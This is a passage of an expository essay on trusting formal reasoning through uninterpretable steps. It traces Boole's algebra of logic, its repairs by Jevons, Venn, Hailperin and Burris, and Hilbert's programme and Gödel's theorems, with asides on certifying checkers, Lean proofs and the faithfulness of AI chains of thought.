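# Trusting formal inference chains that an AI system cannot interpret

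## What it means to reason with steps that have no interpretation

Formal reasoning applies rules to the shape of expressions, regardless of what the expressions mean. Long division, algebra, computer programs and the proofs that logicians write in artificial languages all work this way. Because the rules don't depend on meaning, a derivation can start and end with statements that everyone understands but pass through expressions that stand for nothing anyone can name. Mathematicians were already arguing over such derivations in the nineteenth century. The argument has become practical again because AI systems now produce very long machine-checked proofs and do much of their own calculation in lists of numbers that no person wrote.

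The subject comes down to three questions. May anyone rely on a conclusion reached through steps that have no interpretation? How can someone who doesn't follow the steps verify the conclusion? Are the numbers inside a trained neural network the same kind of thing as the symbols in a written calculation, or do they need different tools?

### Interpretation and soundness

An interpretation assigns meanings to symbols, or to the internal states of a machine, so that each step is a claim that is true or false. The formula "P or Q" is neither true nor false until someone decides what P and Q mean. If P means "it is raining" and Q means "it is snowing", the formula means "it is raining or it is snowing". An uninterpreted step follows the rules of a procedure, but nobody has given it a justified interpretation. An interpretation is justified only if the steps are true under it, a condition that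 is needed because anyone can make up a meaning for a line of symbols afterwards.

A formal check applies fixed rules to the form of an answer or a derivation and needs no grasp of its meaning. One such rule allows the step from "P or Q" and "not P" to "Q". A checker that applies it compares letters and can be entirely ignorant of the weather. But a checker can apply a bad rule just as consistently, for instance the step from "if P then Q" and "Q" to "P". (If it rained, the street is wet; the street is wet; so it rained. Perhaps a pipe burst.)

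These two rules differ in soundness. A sound checker or rule system never accepts a false conclusion from true premises. Of the four possible combinations of truth values for P and Q, only P false and Q true makes both premises of the good rule true, and its conclusion is then also true. The bad rule fails in exactly that case, where both its premises are true but its conclusion is false.

Logicians usually prove soundness line by line. If the premises are true and each rule derives only true lines from true lines, then the last line is true. An uninterpreted step breaks this argument because it is neither true nor false, so the truth of later lines can't be inferred from it. Suppose a farmer has 3 sheep, promises 5 to a neighbour and buys 4 more. Working out 3 − 5 + 4 from left to right first gives −2, which can't be the size of a flock, but the final answer of 2 is still right.

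Someone could defend the calculation in several ways. They could interpret −2 as a debt of two sheep, which makes the middle line an ordinary claim. They could prove in general that using negative numbers in the intermediate steps never gives a wrong count. Or the farmer could deliver the five sheep and count the rest.

### Where the meaning is missing, and for whom

The farmer's −2 and some of the lines in the algebra of logic that George Boole published in 1854 are symbols in the middle of a calculation. They are in plain view and follow explicit rules, but they don't stand for anything.

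Very long proofs pose a different problem. Each line has a meaning that a patient reader could explain, but nobody can take in the whole proof. Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, a set of lecture notes from MIT, describe the noperthedron, a solid that Steininger and Yurkevich used in 2025 to refute the conjecture that every convex polyhedron has room for a hole through which a copy at least as large can pass. The proof divides a five-dimensional parameter space into about 18.7 million regions and deals with each one separately, which is too many cases for anyone to read. Freer and Subramanian also mention a sphere-packing project that in February 2026 incorporated a single AI-generated contribution of more than 50,000 lines, which a determined reviewer might get through.

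A neural network computes with lists of numbers, called vectors, rather than written lines. It is a large formula with adjustable numbers, called weights, which training sets through repeated small corrections. The network turns its input into a vector. Each layer multiplies the vector by weights and applies a simple nonlinear function to produce the next vector, and the last vector determines the output. An internal representation is a pattern in these vectors that carries information the network uses. If a researcher can tell from a vector whether a number in the input was odd, the vector carries that information. To show that the network uses it, she has to alter the pattern and see the output change accordingly. Mechanistic interpretability uses such methods to study which algorithm a trained network carries out. Nobody chose what the patterns mean, so an interpretation of them is a hypothesis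 that experiments can support or refute, whereas the meaning of "+" in a textbook is a convention.

Language models can also write a chain of thought, which is text that comes before the answer. The answer may depend on this text, because the model takes its own earlier words as input. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) note in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* that such intermediate steps improve performance. A reader can interpret every sentence, because the text is in ordinary language, but the sentences may not match the process that produced the answer. Researchers call this match faithfulness. Amit and colleagues caution that a model that explains itself may argue for a wrong answer. A model can write a readable chain of thought while also calculating with vectors that nobody has deciphered. In latent reasoning, the model passes vectors from step to step instead of words.

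It also matters who lacks the interpretation. Take John Pollard's rho algorithm of 1975, which finds factors of whole numbers. To factor 8051, it starts from 2 and repeatedly squares, adds 1 and keeps the remainder on division by 8051, giving 5, 26, 677, 7474, 2839, 871. Along the way, it subtracts certain pairs of terms and looks for a divisor that each difference shares with 8051. The difference 871 − 677 is 194, and the greatest common divisor of 194 and 8051 is 97, which is a factor of 8051.

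A processor runs this without any explanation of what 677 is for, and a student who has only the recipe has no explanation either. A number theorist can explain it. Both 677 and 871 leave the remainder 95 on division by 97, so their difference is a multiple of 97. A sequence of this kind must eventually repeat a remainder because there are only 97 possible remainders. The student can learn this explanation or take the number theorist's word that it exists. For a vector that no researcher has decoded, the student has no such expert to rely on.

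Language models add a complication, because anyone can ask one what its steps mean and get a fluent reply. The same network generates that reply, so it remains a hypothesis until someone tests it against the vectors.

### Checking an answer, a derivation or a procedure

Anyone can confirm that 83 and 97 are factors of 8051 by multiplying them (83 × 97 = 8051), without knowing the theory of the rho algorithm or any other theory. *Quadratic Sieve*, a set of lecture slides, gets the same factors from 8051 = 90² − 7² = (90 + 7)(90 − 7), and notes that it takes luck to spot two squares that work. The factors could also have come from a guess or a neural network, and the same multiplication would confirm them. *Program Correctness through Self-Certification*, a survey of methods for checking programs one run at a time, compares the idea to testing a subtraction by adding back, which children learn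 at school.

The multiplication shows only that 83 and 97 are factors of 8051. Showing that they are prime takes a few more divisions (by 2, 3, 5 and 7). If the finder had answered "8051 is prime", there would have been no factors to multiply.

Some answers are hard to check by themselves but easy to check with a little extra data, a certificate. Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues (2013), in *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations*, use greatest common divisors as their illustration. The rho algorithm needed the greatest common divisor of 8051 and 194, and got 97. That 97 divides both numbers is easy to see, but is there a larger common divisor? The certificate is a pair of integers, 1 and −41, for which

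97 = 1 × 8051 − 41 × 194.

Since 97 = 8051 − 41 × 194, any number that divides both 8051 and 194 also divides 97, so it cannot be larger than 97. Alkassar and colleagues write that the user need not care how the answer and the certificate were found. They also acknowledge that the program that found them may still be incorrect, and that on another input it may fail to produce an answer and a certificate that pass the check.

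So the multiplication doesn't show whether the finder will be right next time. A program that prints "83 × 97" for every input passes the test on 8051. The trick with squares is a real method, but it is slow on some numbers. For 8051, the first square to try, 90², works. For 8047 = 13 × 619, the method has to try every number from 90 to 316 to find a difference of two squares, while trial division finds a factor at the sixth prime.

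A system's track record is limited evidence about its next answer. Amit and colleagues imagine a student whose language model scores 90% on algebra benchmarks and answers "42" to his question. Because the score is an average over many questions, it gives him some reason to trust the model in general but doesn't guarantee that this answer is correct. A check on the individual answer would provide that guarantee.

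Checking a derivation means examining every step, and a derivation can fail this check even when its answer is correct. For example, striking out the 6s in 16/64 gives the correct answer, 1/4, but cancelling digits this way is not a valid rule. For many theorems, the derivation is also the only thing to check, because a claim about all whole numbers cannot be tested by trying each one.

A proof assistant is software in which people or programs write proofs in a formal language, and which checks those proofs step by step. In Lean, the proof assistant that Freer and Subramanian describe, a user states a theorem and then either writes a proof or has automated tools, including AI models, search for one. A small program called the kernel accepts or rejects the result. Freer and Subramanian compare a Lean proof to a certificate. Because the kernel checks the proof, the search that produced it can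 be arbitrarily complicated and unreliable.

The kernel cannot check whether the formal statement is the one its author meant. For instance, Lean's mathematical library sets the derivative of a function to 0 wherever no derivative exists. Under that convention, the rule that xᵖ has derivative p·xᵖ⁻¹ holds unconditionally, but for the ordinary derivative the library requires that x is not 0 or that p is at least 1. A reader who doesn't know the convention will think the theorem is stronger than it is. The trusted base is everything that must be correct for a check to mean what people think it means, and it includes both the kernel and the reader's understanding of the statement.

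The most demanding check is to prove that a procedure is correct on all inputs. This is fairly easy for trial division, because every composite number has a prime factor no larger than its square root, so a search up to the square root cannot miss one. But a program that carries out the method needs its own proof, which can take a lot of work. *Program Correctness through Self-Certification* cites a compiler optimisation of 1,000 lines whose proof ran to 10,000 lines and took an expert more than a year. It takes less work to leave the complicated program unverified, have it produce certificates, and verify only the program that checks them.

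Even a simple checker can be wrong. Abdulaziz, Mehlhorn and Nipkow (2019) describe an example in *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms*. LEDA, a software library for problems on graphs (networks of points joined by edges), has a program that looks for the largest possible matching, a set of edges no two of which share an endpoint. The program came with a checker that fits on a page, and the developers argued that the checker was evidently correct. More than a decade later, an attempt to verify it formally revealed that it never tested whether the edges in the matching belonged to the graph. Abdulaziz and colleagues suppose that the developers had assumed that they did.

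A sound checker cannot rely on that kind of assumption. Amit and colleagues define soundness for checkers that make random choices. Let F*(x) be the correct answer to the input x. For every input x, every wrong answer y ≠ F*(x) and every possible source of answers, the probability that the checker accepts y must be at most some small number s. LEDA's own matching program may never have returned an edge from outside the graph, but because the definition covers every possible source, a sound checker has to reject such an answer from any program, including one whose workings nobody understands.

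## Boole's algebra of logic and its uninterpretable steps

The English mathematician George Boole set out his algebra of logic in *The Laws of Thought* (1854). In the fifth chapter, he defended the steps that had no logical interpretation by pointing out that mathematicians had long used the square root of −1 in the same way.

### The precedent of √−1

No positive or negative number has the square −1, but the symbol √−1, or i for short, helps to find ordinary numbers. The classic case comes from Rafael Bombelli, an Italian algebraist of the sixteenth century, who studied the equation x³ = 15x + 4. Algebraists already had a formula for equations of the form x³ = px + q:

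x = ∛(q/2 + √D) + ∛(q/2 − √D), where D = (q/2)² − (p/3)³.

Here p = 15 and q = 4, so D = 4 − 125 = −121 and √D = 11i. The formula therefore calls for the cube roots of 2 + 11i and 2 − 11i. Bombelli treated i like any other number, except that i² = −1. Multiplying out gives

(2 + i)³ = 8 + 12i + 6i² + i³ = 8 + 12i − 6 − i = 2 + 11i,

and in the same way (2 − i)³ = 2 − 11i. So x = (2 + i) + (2 − i) = 4. The two i's cancel, and 4 is a solution, because 4³ = 64 = 15 × 4 + 4.

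A sceptic about i can still do that last check. Boole's own example was trigonometry, where there is no such quick test. Burris and Sankappanavar (2014), in *Boole's Principles of Symbolical Reasoning*, suggest that he was thinking of results like De Moivre's theorem:

(cos θ + i sin θ)ⁿ = cos nθ + i sin nθ.

For n = 2, the left side multiplies out to cos²θ − sin²θ + 2i sin θ cos θ. Matching the parts with and without i gives cos 2θ = cos²θ − sin²θ and sin 2θ = 2 sin θ cos θ. Both equations are about ordinary angles, and nobody can confirm them by trying every angle.

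George Peacock, a Cambridge mathematician, had offered a general account of such reasoning in his *Treatise on Algebra* of 1830. He separated arithmetical algebra, which deals with positive numbers and in which a − b is defined only when a is larger than b, from symbolical algebra, which has the same laws without that restriction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *George Boole*, Peacock's principle of the permanence of equivalent forms means that general results of arithmetical algebra are laws of symbolical algebra, and that any result of symbolical algebra that makes sense for positive numbers is true of them.

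The equation (a − b)(c − d) = ac − ad − bc + bd holds for positive numbers whenever a exceeds b and c exceeds d. Symbolical algebra extends the equation to all values. Setting a and c to 0 then gives (−b)(−d) = bd, the rule that the product of two negatives is positive. On Peacock's view, −b and √−1 need no interpretation as long as the final result is about positive numbers. Peacock adopted this claim of soundness as a principle instead of proving it.

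### Classes that cannot always be added

Boole's letters stand for classes of things. The symbol 1 stands for the universe (everything under discussion) and 0 stands for nothing. The product xy is the class of things that are in both x and y, so x² = x. For example, if x is the class of sheep, xx is also the class of sheep. The sum x + y combines two classes, but only if they have no members in common. The difference x − y removes y from x, but only if y lies wholly inside x. Boole called sums and differences that don't meet these conditions uninterpretable.

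The restrictions come from his wish to keep ordinary algebra. If x + y is a class, then it must equal its own square. But ordinary algebra, together with x² = x and y² = y, gives

(x + y)² = x² + 2xy + y² = x + 2xy + y,

which equals x + y only if 2xy = 0, that is, if x and y have no common members. In the same way, x − y equals its own square only if y = xy, which puts y inside x. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Boole wrote this argument down only in unpublished notes.

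Boole did not follow the restrictions in the middle of a calculation, though. For example, his algebra can express the things that are in x or y but not both as x + y − 2xy. Subtracting 2xy removes the common members, which x + y includes twice. If the classes overlap, x + y is not a class, but the whole expression equals x(1 − y) + (1 − x)y, a sum of two classes with no common members.

Boole laid down three conditions for valid reasoning of this kind:

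1. The symbols in the premises have a fixed interpretation, and the reasoner correctly determines their laws from it.
2. Every step obeys those laws, whether or not its result is interpretable.
3. The final result is interpretable, and the reasoner interprets it in the same way as the premises.

He claimed that anyone who keeps to these conditions will reach only valid conclusions. The farmer who works out 3 − 5 + 4 from left to right keeps to all of them.

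### From clean beasts to beasts that chew the cud

One of Boole's examples, which Waszek and Schlimm (2021), in *Uninterpretable symbols, algebra, and instrumentalism in Boole*, work through, starts from a rule of Jewish dietary law. Clean beasts are those that both divide the hoof and chew the cud. With x for clean beasts, y for beasts that divide the hoof and z for beasts that chew the cud, the rule becomes x = yz. Boole wanted to describe z in terms of x and y, so he divided:

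z = x/y.

This is bolder than adding two classes that overlap. Boole had not explained what it means to divide one class by another, and even in arithmetic z = x/y follows from x = yz only if y is not 0. He acknowledged that the equation was not yet in an interpretable form. He then applied a theorem that he called development, which splits any expression f(x, y) into four parts, one for each way of being in or out of x and y:

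f(x, y) = a·xy + b·x(1 − y) + c·(1 − x)y + d·(1 − x)(1 − y).

The coefficients are a = f(1, 1), b = f(1, 0), c = f(0, 1) and d = f(0, 0). For f(x, y) = x/y, they are a = 1/1 = 1, b = 1/0, c = 0/1 = 0 and d = 0/0.

Boole read each coefficient as an instruction about how much of the corresponding class belongs to z.

| Class | Coefficient | Boole's reading | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| xy: clean, divides the hoof | 1 | All of them chew the cud | Sheep |
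| x(1 − y): clean, does not divide the hoof | 1/0 | There are no such beasts | None |
| (1 − x)y: unclean, divides the hoof | 0 | None of them chew the cud | Pig |
| (1 − x)(1 − y): unclean, does not divide the hoof | 0/0 | Some, none or all of them chew the cud | Camel (does), horse (does not) |

So the beasts that chew the cud are the clean beasts, which also divide the hoof, plus an indefinite number of unclean beasts that don't divide the hoof. Ordinary reasoning confirms this result. By the rule, a clean beast both divides the hoof and chews the cud. An unclean beast that divides the hoof can't chew the cud, or it would be clean. An unclean beast that doesn't divide the hoof may or may not chew the cud.

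*The Laws of Thought* gives no definition of division that explains why 1/0 should mean "there are none" and 0/0 should mean "some, none or all". To many readers, these interpretations looked like rules made up to get the right answer.

### Jevons's objection and the repairs

William Stanley Jevons, a young logician, wrote to Boole in 1863 with a more basic complaint. He thought it obvious that x + x = x, since the things that are sheep or sheep are just the sheep. Boole replied that this is not true in logic, although x + x = 0 is equivalent to x = 0. He could hardly accept Jevons's equation and keep ordinary subtraction, because subtracting x from both sides would give x = 0, making every class empty. In his last attempt to persuade Boole, Jevons granted that the system was probably consistent with itself, and asked whether it corresponded to "the Logic of common thought".

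In *Pure Logic* (1864), Jevons let + join any two classes, overlapping or not, and discarded division. Every expression then stands for a class, but ordinary subtraction no longer works. For instance, 1 + y = 1 + z holds for any classes y and z, because adding anything to the universe, 1, leaves the universe. Cancelling the 1s to conclude that y = z is therefore invalid. Jevons's version developed into what is now called Boolean algebra, which therefore differs from the algebra Boole used.

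John Venn kept division and gave it a meaning. In his *Symbolic Logic* of 1881, x/y is the most general class that becomes x when restricted to members of y, so z = x/y means the same as x = yz. Jeremy Heis, in a passage that Waszek and Schlimm quote, credits both Venn and the German logician Ernst Schröder with treating division as "logical abstraction". If y is the class of things that divide the hoof, multiplying by y adds the qualification "that divides the hoof", and dividing by y removes it.

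Schröder, like Jevons before him, read + inclusively. *Boole's Method I. A Modern Version* (Burris and Sankappanavar, 2018) presents a rigorous version of Boole's method, based largely on Schröder's later work, that uses only operations that apply to every class. Boole's procedures carry over almost word for word, so the problems themselves did not require the uninterpretable steps, which came from his notation.

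Boole worked on a repair too, and his was more conservative. Waszek (2025), in *Boole's Late Manuscript 'On the Nature of Thought'*, edits an unpublished text that he dates most probably to late 1863, when Boole was hoping to publish his views before Jevons's book came out. Boole left his restricted + and − as they were and rearranged the method so that every expression along the way names a class. For example, in *The Laws of Thought*, he would turn an equation X = Y into X − Y = 0, which is uninterpretable unless Y lies inside X. In the manuscript, he turned it into

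X(1 − Y) + (1 − X)Y = 0,

which says that nothing belongs to one of the classes without belonging to the other.

Applied to the clean beasts, this gives x(1 − yz) + (1 − x)yz = 0. Developing it with respect to z gives

Az + B(1 − z) = 0, where A = x(1 − y) + (1 − x)y and B = x.

In words, nothing in A chews the cud, and nothing in B fails to. The older method would now form (B − A)z = B, where B − A need not be a class. In the manuscript, Boole proved that he could use a different equation instead:

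[A(1 − B) + (1 − A)B]z = B.

In this example the bracket works out to y, so the equation is yz = x, the original premise. The preparation changes nothing here because the premise is so simple, but it is useful when there are several premises. The remaining step is division. Boole defined M/N as the most general class whose members in common with N make up M, much as Venn would in 1881.

The strange coefficients 0/0 and 1/0 can now be explained. 0/0 is a class whose intersection with the empty class is empty. This is true of every class, which is why 0/0 is read as "some, none or all". 1/0 would be a class whose intersection with the empty class is the universe. No such class exists, so the premises can hold only if the part with this coefficient is empty.

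Waszek judges the manuscript largely successful. He finds one gap, an assumption about the form of the solution that Boole did not prove, and shows that the method works without it. Boole still held that his original steps were legitimate and never thought the new version was necessary. He died in December 1864 without publishing it.

### Why the general principle is false

Burris and Sankappanavar show that Boole was wrong to think uninterpretable steps do no harm, a question that these repairs leave open. They use a system with only two elements, 0 and 1, in which 0 + 0 = 0 and 1 + 1 = 1, but 0 + 1 and 1 + 0 have no value.

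In this system, the laws x + y = x and x + y = y both hold whenever the sum has a value. Boole's conditions therefore allow us to write x = x + y = y and conclude that x = y for all x and y. Setting x to 0 and y to 1 gives 0 = 1. This is false, even though the interpretation is fixed, the laws are correct, every step obeys them and the last line is interpretable. The error comes from the middle term, 0 + 1, which has no value and so can't equal anything.

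Boole could have found a counterexample to his three conditions in his own book. For every class x, x² = x, so under his conditions a reasoner may apply this law to any expression, including 2x. Then (2x)² = 2x. But (2x)² is also 4x² = 4x, so 4x = 2x, which gives 2x = 0 and then x = 0, meaning that every class is empty. Boole avoided this result by applying x² = x only to single letters. He needed that restriction, but his three conditions do not include it.

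### Why Boole's own results are right

In *Boole's Logic and Probability* (1976), Theodore Hailperin found why Boole's method kept giving correct answers even though the principle is false. *Discovering an Algebra of Classes in the Algebra of Numbers* (Burris, 2023) gives a short account of the reason. Hailperin extended the classes to what he called signed multisets, which assign an integer to each thing in the universe. The integer can be thought of as the number of times the multiset contains that thing, with negative numbers allowed. An ordinary class assigns 1 to its members and 0 to everything else. To add, subtract or multiply two signed multisets, one adds, subtracts or multiplies their integers separately for each thing.

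Suppose the universe consists of a sheep, a pig and a camel, in that order. The class y of beasts that divide the hoof is (1, 1, 0), and the class z of beasts that chew the cud is (1, 0, 1). Then

y + z = (2, 1, 1)

yz = (1, 0, 0)

y + z − 2yz = (0, 1, 1).

The first line is a definite signed multiset but not a class, because it contains the sheep twice. The last line is a class again, containing the pig and the camel, the two animals with exactly one of the features.

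Signed multisets supply the missing interpretation, since any line that Boole wrote with +, − and × is a true or false claim about them. They obey the laws of ordinary algebra because the integers do. So if the premises are true, every later line is true as well, and if the last line mentions only classes, it is true of classes, because the new operations agree with Boole's wherever his apply. (Logicians study such detours as conservative extensions, richer theories that prove nothing new in the language of the theories they extend.) The law x² = x must be restricted to single letters because only the integers 0 and 1 equal their own squares. The law is therefore true of classes and of no other signed multisets, and 2x is usually not a class.

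The two-element system can't have an extension like this, because in a larger system that obeyed the same laws, 0 + 1 would need a value equal to both 0 and 1.

Burris and Sankappanavar prove that this is the general criterion. Their theorem concerns Horn sentences, which are roughly statements of the form "if these equations hold, then that equation holds". Suppose a system's operations apply only in some cases and its laws are Horn sentences. Then every Horn sentence that follows from the laws by ordinary logic is true in the system if and only if the system embeds in one that obeys the same laws and whose operations always apply. Embedding a system means placing it inside the larger one without merging any two elements or changing any result it already had. The theorem also allows for laws such as x² = x that hold only for the original elements.

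The limit to Horn sentences matters because other sentences can be true of the integers but false of classes. One example is "If x² = x, then x = 0 or x = 1", which fails for the class of sheep because that class is neither empty nor the universe. It isn't a Horn sentence, because its conclusion joins two equations with "or".

For Boole's algebra there is an even simpler test. A Horn sentence holds in it exactly when it holds for integers with every variable limited to 0 and 1, as Burris explains. Boole had asserted something very close to this in 1854, but the precise version dates from 2013. With it, anyone can check the result about the clean beasts in a few lines. Writing the indefinite remainder as the part of z that lies outside both x and y, the claim is

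if x = yz, then z = xy + z(1 − x)(1 − y).

Only four of the eight ways to assign 0 or 1 to x, y and z satisfy x = yz. They are (1, 1, 1) for the sheep, (0, 1, 0) for the pig, (0, 0, 1) for the camel and (0, 0, 0) for the horse. The equation for z is true in all four, and so is x(1 − y) = 0, Boole's finding that every clean beast divides the hoof.

This test confirms the conclusion but not the line z = x/y. As in arithmetic, 1/0 has no value in signed multisets, so Hailperin's embedding leaves division out. Burris states Boole's method of solving equations in a form that needs no division, and the definition in Boole's manuscript also avoids the unexplained fraction. Hailperin's analysis also omits statements about "some" members of a class, which Boole handled with an extra symbol that logicians have disputed ever since.

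### Whether one example can establish the principle

Boole did not have Hailperin's explanation. He argued instead that a single clear example is enough to establish a law in logic, whereas the natural sciences need many observations. He thought that the mind sees the general law in one derivation that passes through uninterpretable steps to an interpretable result, and that more examples give no further reason to believe it.

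Burris and Sankappanavar point out that Boole never produced the decisive example. He offered √−1 as an illustration, but added that any explanation of its use would covertly assume the principle. This claim was already untrue when he wrote it, because in 1837 William Rowan Hamilton had defined complex numbers as pairs of real numbers, with the multiplication rule (a, b)(c, d) = (ac − bd, ad + bc). The symbol i is then the pair (0, 1), and its square is (−1, 0), the pair that stands for −1. Bombelli's lines become true statements about pairs. The use of √−1 is therefore safe for the same kind of reason as Boole's logic, because the ordinary numbers embed in a larger system in which every step has a meaning.

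Bombelli's cubic could serve as the single example, since it meets all of Boole's conditions and ends in a correct answer. If that were enough to establish the principle, the principle would also hold for the two-element system, where it leads to 0 = 1. Even that system has a successful example, because the chain x = x + y = y becomes 1 = 1 + 1 = 1 when both letters are 1. The same chain fails when the letters differ. The logician Graham Priest made the general objection in a 1999 review, writing that one can't simply read off the truth of a general rule from a particular case.

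Boole's claim has some merit, because a single example can establish a general result if the reasoning uses nothing peculiar to the example. Someone who cuts a five-by-five square of dots into L-shaped strips of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 dots can see that the first n odd numbers add up to n², because the same cuts work for a square of any size. That example is convincing because it shows why the result is true. In Bombelli's calculation, by contrast, a reader sees the i's cancel and the answer pass its test, but the calculation doesn't show why steps involving i can't lead to a false statement about ordinary numbers.

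Waszek reports that in some of his later drafts Boole tried a different defence, an appeal to "a large induction" over the practice of mathematics. Many successes are better evidence than one, but they support a narrower conclusion than the general principle, namely that the next calculation of the same kind will come out right. The standard examples, numbers with √−1 and Boole's classes, both have suitable embeddings. Boole would therefore have seen consistently correct results in them whether or not the general principle was true, and he could not infer from them what would happen in a system without an embedding. The student whose language model scores 90% on algebra benchmarks is in a similar position, and he also may not know which questions are of the same kind.

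Hailperin's embedding justifies Boole's method better than any record of successes could, because it covers derivations nobody has tried and shows where the guarantee stops. Nobody found such an embedding for Boole's algebra until 1976, 122 years after Boole called it an "unquestionable fact" that a conclusion can be valid even if the steps leading to it can't be interpreted.

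## Hilbert's programme and the limits of a system's trust in its own proofs

Hailperin justified Boole's algebra by finding objects for its uninterpretable lines to describe. In the early 1920s, the German mathematician David Hilbert proposed a justification that needs no such objects. He wanted to write all of mathematics as a formal system and prove that it can never derive a contradiction. Such a proof would guarantee that one large class of theorems is true, whatever the lines leading to them mean.

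### Real and ideal statements

Hilbert was answering L. E. J. Brouwer and Hermann Weyl, who objected to proofs that treat an infinite collection as if it were complete. He accepted that one part of mathematics is more secure than the rest. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hilbert's Program*, this part deals with numerals written as rows of strokes, such as 11 and 111, and with operations a person can carry out on them. The equation 2 + 3 = 3 + 2 means that 11 followed by 111 is the same row as 111 followed by 11. For a particular prime p, Hilbert also allowed "there is a prime between p + 1 and p! + 1", because it abbreviates a finite list of cases. He called this kind of reasoning finitary.

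General statements such as "1 + n = n + 1 for every n" are harder to classify. Nobody can check every number, so Hilbert read the statement as a claim about whichever number someone supplies. Its negation, that the equation is false for some n, has no finitary meaning, since a search for such an n might never end.

Hilbert called directly verifiable statements real and the others, such as statements about arbitrary infinite sets, ideal. In 1928 he counted only statements about particular numbers as real. The logician Craig Smorynski later included general statements of the form "every n has property A", where a computation can decide whether a given number has A. Logicians call these Π₁ statements. An example is Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes.

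Like Boole, Hilbert appealed to the precedent of the imaginary numbers. He wrote that ideal statements "have no meaning in themselves". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes this as a point about method, that ideal statements need no direct meaning, just as physicists can theorise about electrons without seeing them. Weyl asked why a system's consistency should be a reason to believe what it proves, since a false story can also be consistent.

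### How consistency can guarantee truth

A University of Birmingham page credits Hilbert with an answer for Π₁ statements. Suppose that T, a consistent theory with enough arithmetic to reproduce any finished calculation, proves that every n has property A.

1. Suppose that, in spite of this, some number m lacks A.
2. A finite calculation shows that m lacks A. For Goldbach's conjecture, it would subtract each prime below m from m and find that the difference is never prime.
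3. T can reproduce this calculation line by line, so T proves that m lacks A.
4. T also proves that m has A, because that is one case of the general theorem.
5. T therefore proves a contradiction. But T is consistent, so there is no such m.

The argument doesn't depend on how T proved the theorem, so the conclusion is true even if the derivation uses infinite sets or contains lines that nobody can interpret. Boole's three conditions did not require consistency, and the two-element system that refuted his principle derived 0 = 1.

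The argument fails for statements of the form "some number has property A". If no number has property A, a consistent theory can still prove that one does, because refuting the claim would take infinitely many calculations.

Beyond truth, Hilbert wanted ideal mathematics to be a conservative extension of real mathematics, so that it would prove no statement in the language of real mathematics that real mathematics could not prove itself. Adding √−1 to the real numbers is conservative, because Hamilton's pairs of real numbers turn any proof that uses √−1 into a proof about real numbers alone. A theory T can also be conservative over a theory S for only a certain class of sentences, which means that S proves every sentence in that class that T proves.

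A finitary consistency proof would give Hilbert the same result for ideal mathematics and Π₁ statements. Suppose ideal mathematics proves that every number n has property A. If a given number lacked A, the five steps above would lead to a contradiction within ideal mathematics, which the consistency proof has ruled out. This reasoning is finitary, so the statement also has a finitary proof.

Hilbert also had a technique for finding the consistency proof. *Hilbert's Program and Infinity* (2026) describes his full system for arithmetic, in which the ideal elements are ε-terms. The term εx A(x) stands for some number with property A, if there is one. Hilbert planned to replace every such term in a derivation with an actual number. He would start with 0 everywhere, and if a line came out false, he would substitute a better number found in the derivation and try again. If this process always ended,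 any derivation of 0 = 1 would become a series of true calculations ending in a false one, which is impossible.

In 1928, Hilbert told the International Congress of Mathematicians that Wilhelm Ackermann and John von Neumann had established the consistency of number theory. Von Neumann later found a counterexample to Ackermann's substitution procedure, but a more serious problem had already emerged.

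### What Gödel's second theorem removes

Kurt Gödel numbered formulas and derivations so that statements about them became statements of arithmetic. The consistency of a theory T becomes the Π₁ sentence Con(T), "no number encodes a derivation of 0 = 1 in T". He announced his second incompleteness theorem in 1930. If T is consistent, contains a modest amount of arithmetic, and has axioms that a program can list, then T does not prove Con(T).

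A proof in T of Con(T), the statement that T is consistent, would be worth little by itself, because an inconsistent theory proves everything, including its own consistency. Hilbert hoped to justify a strong theory by weaker, finitary methods. But if T can reproduce all finitary reasoning, a finitary proof of Con(T) would also be a proof in T, and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules that out for any consistent T.

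Gödel and Paul Bernays, Hilbert's assistant, at first thought that some finitary methods might lie outside T. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, logicians have almost universally accepted since about 1934 that Peano arithmetic, the standard theory of whole numbers, can reproduce the methods Hilbert's school had used. Gerhard Gentzen proved Peano arithmetic consistent in 1936, but he needed a form of induction that goes beyond it.

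Gödel's theorem also yields a consistent theory that proves a falsehood. Take Peano arithmetic and add the axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent". The result is consistent, because otherwise Peano arithmetic would refute the new axiom and so prove its own consistency. Yet it proves that some number encodes a derivation of 0 = 1 in Peano arithmetic, and no such number exists. So Weyl's doubt was justified for statements that something exists.

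### What survives of the programme

Smorynski argued in 1977 that Gödel's first theorem was enough by itself to defeat Hilbert's programme. For any consistent theory S of real mathematics, the theorem gives a true Π₁ sentence that S does not prove. Ideal mathematics does prove it, so ideal mathematics is not conservative over S.

The philosopher Michael Detlefsen replied that ideal mathematics is an instrument, so it only has to avoid conflict with real mathematics and is allowed to prove real statements that the real theory can't. This seems right, since nobody rejects a telescope for showing stars that are invisible to the naked eye. By the five-step argument, any consistent theory meets Detlefsen's requirement, but he still needs a reason to think that the theory is consistent.

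Detlefsen pointed out that Con(T) is only one way to express T's consistency in arithmetic, and that T can prove some of the others. One of these alternatives counts a derivation as a proof only if no shorter derivation reaches the opposite conclusion. Because 0 ≠ 1 has a short derivation, T can prove that any longer derivation of 0 = 1 doesn't count, and it can check the shorter ones individually. This doesn't help someone who worries that T might derive 0 = 1 in the ordinary sense, because the definition disregards such a derivation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is doubtful that Hilbert would have accepted definitions of this kind.

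Parts of the programme have succeeded without any change of definition. Primitive recursive arithmetic, or PRA, is a weak theory that many logicians identify with finitary reasoning, though some think it goes too far. The theory WKL₀ includes an ideal principle, weak König's lemma: every infinite tree that splits at most two ways at each point contains an infinite path. The lemma provides no general method for computing the path. WKL₀ proves a good deal of advanced mathematics, including the Hahn–Banach theorem, a basic result of functional analysis.

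WKL₀ is conservative over PRA for Π₂ sentences, which have the form "for every x there is a y such that A(x, y)", such as "for every number there is a larger prime". If a Π₂ sentence can be proved in WKL₀ with the help of infinite paths, it can therefore also be proved in PRA without them. This result goes further than the five-step argument, because Π₂ sentences claim that something exists. Gödel's theorem rules out a finitary reduction of this kind for all of mathematics, but logicians can still ask which parts have one.

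### A reasoner that doesn't reread its proofs

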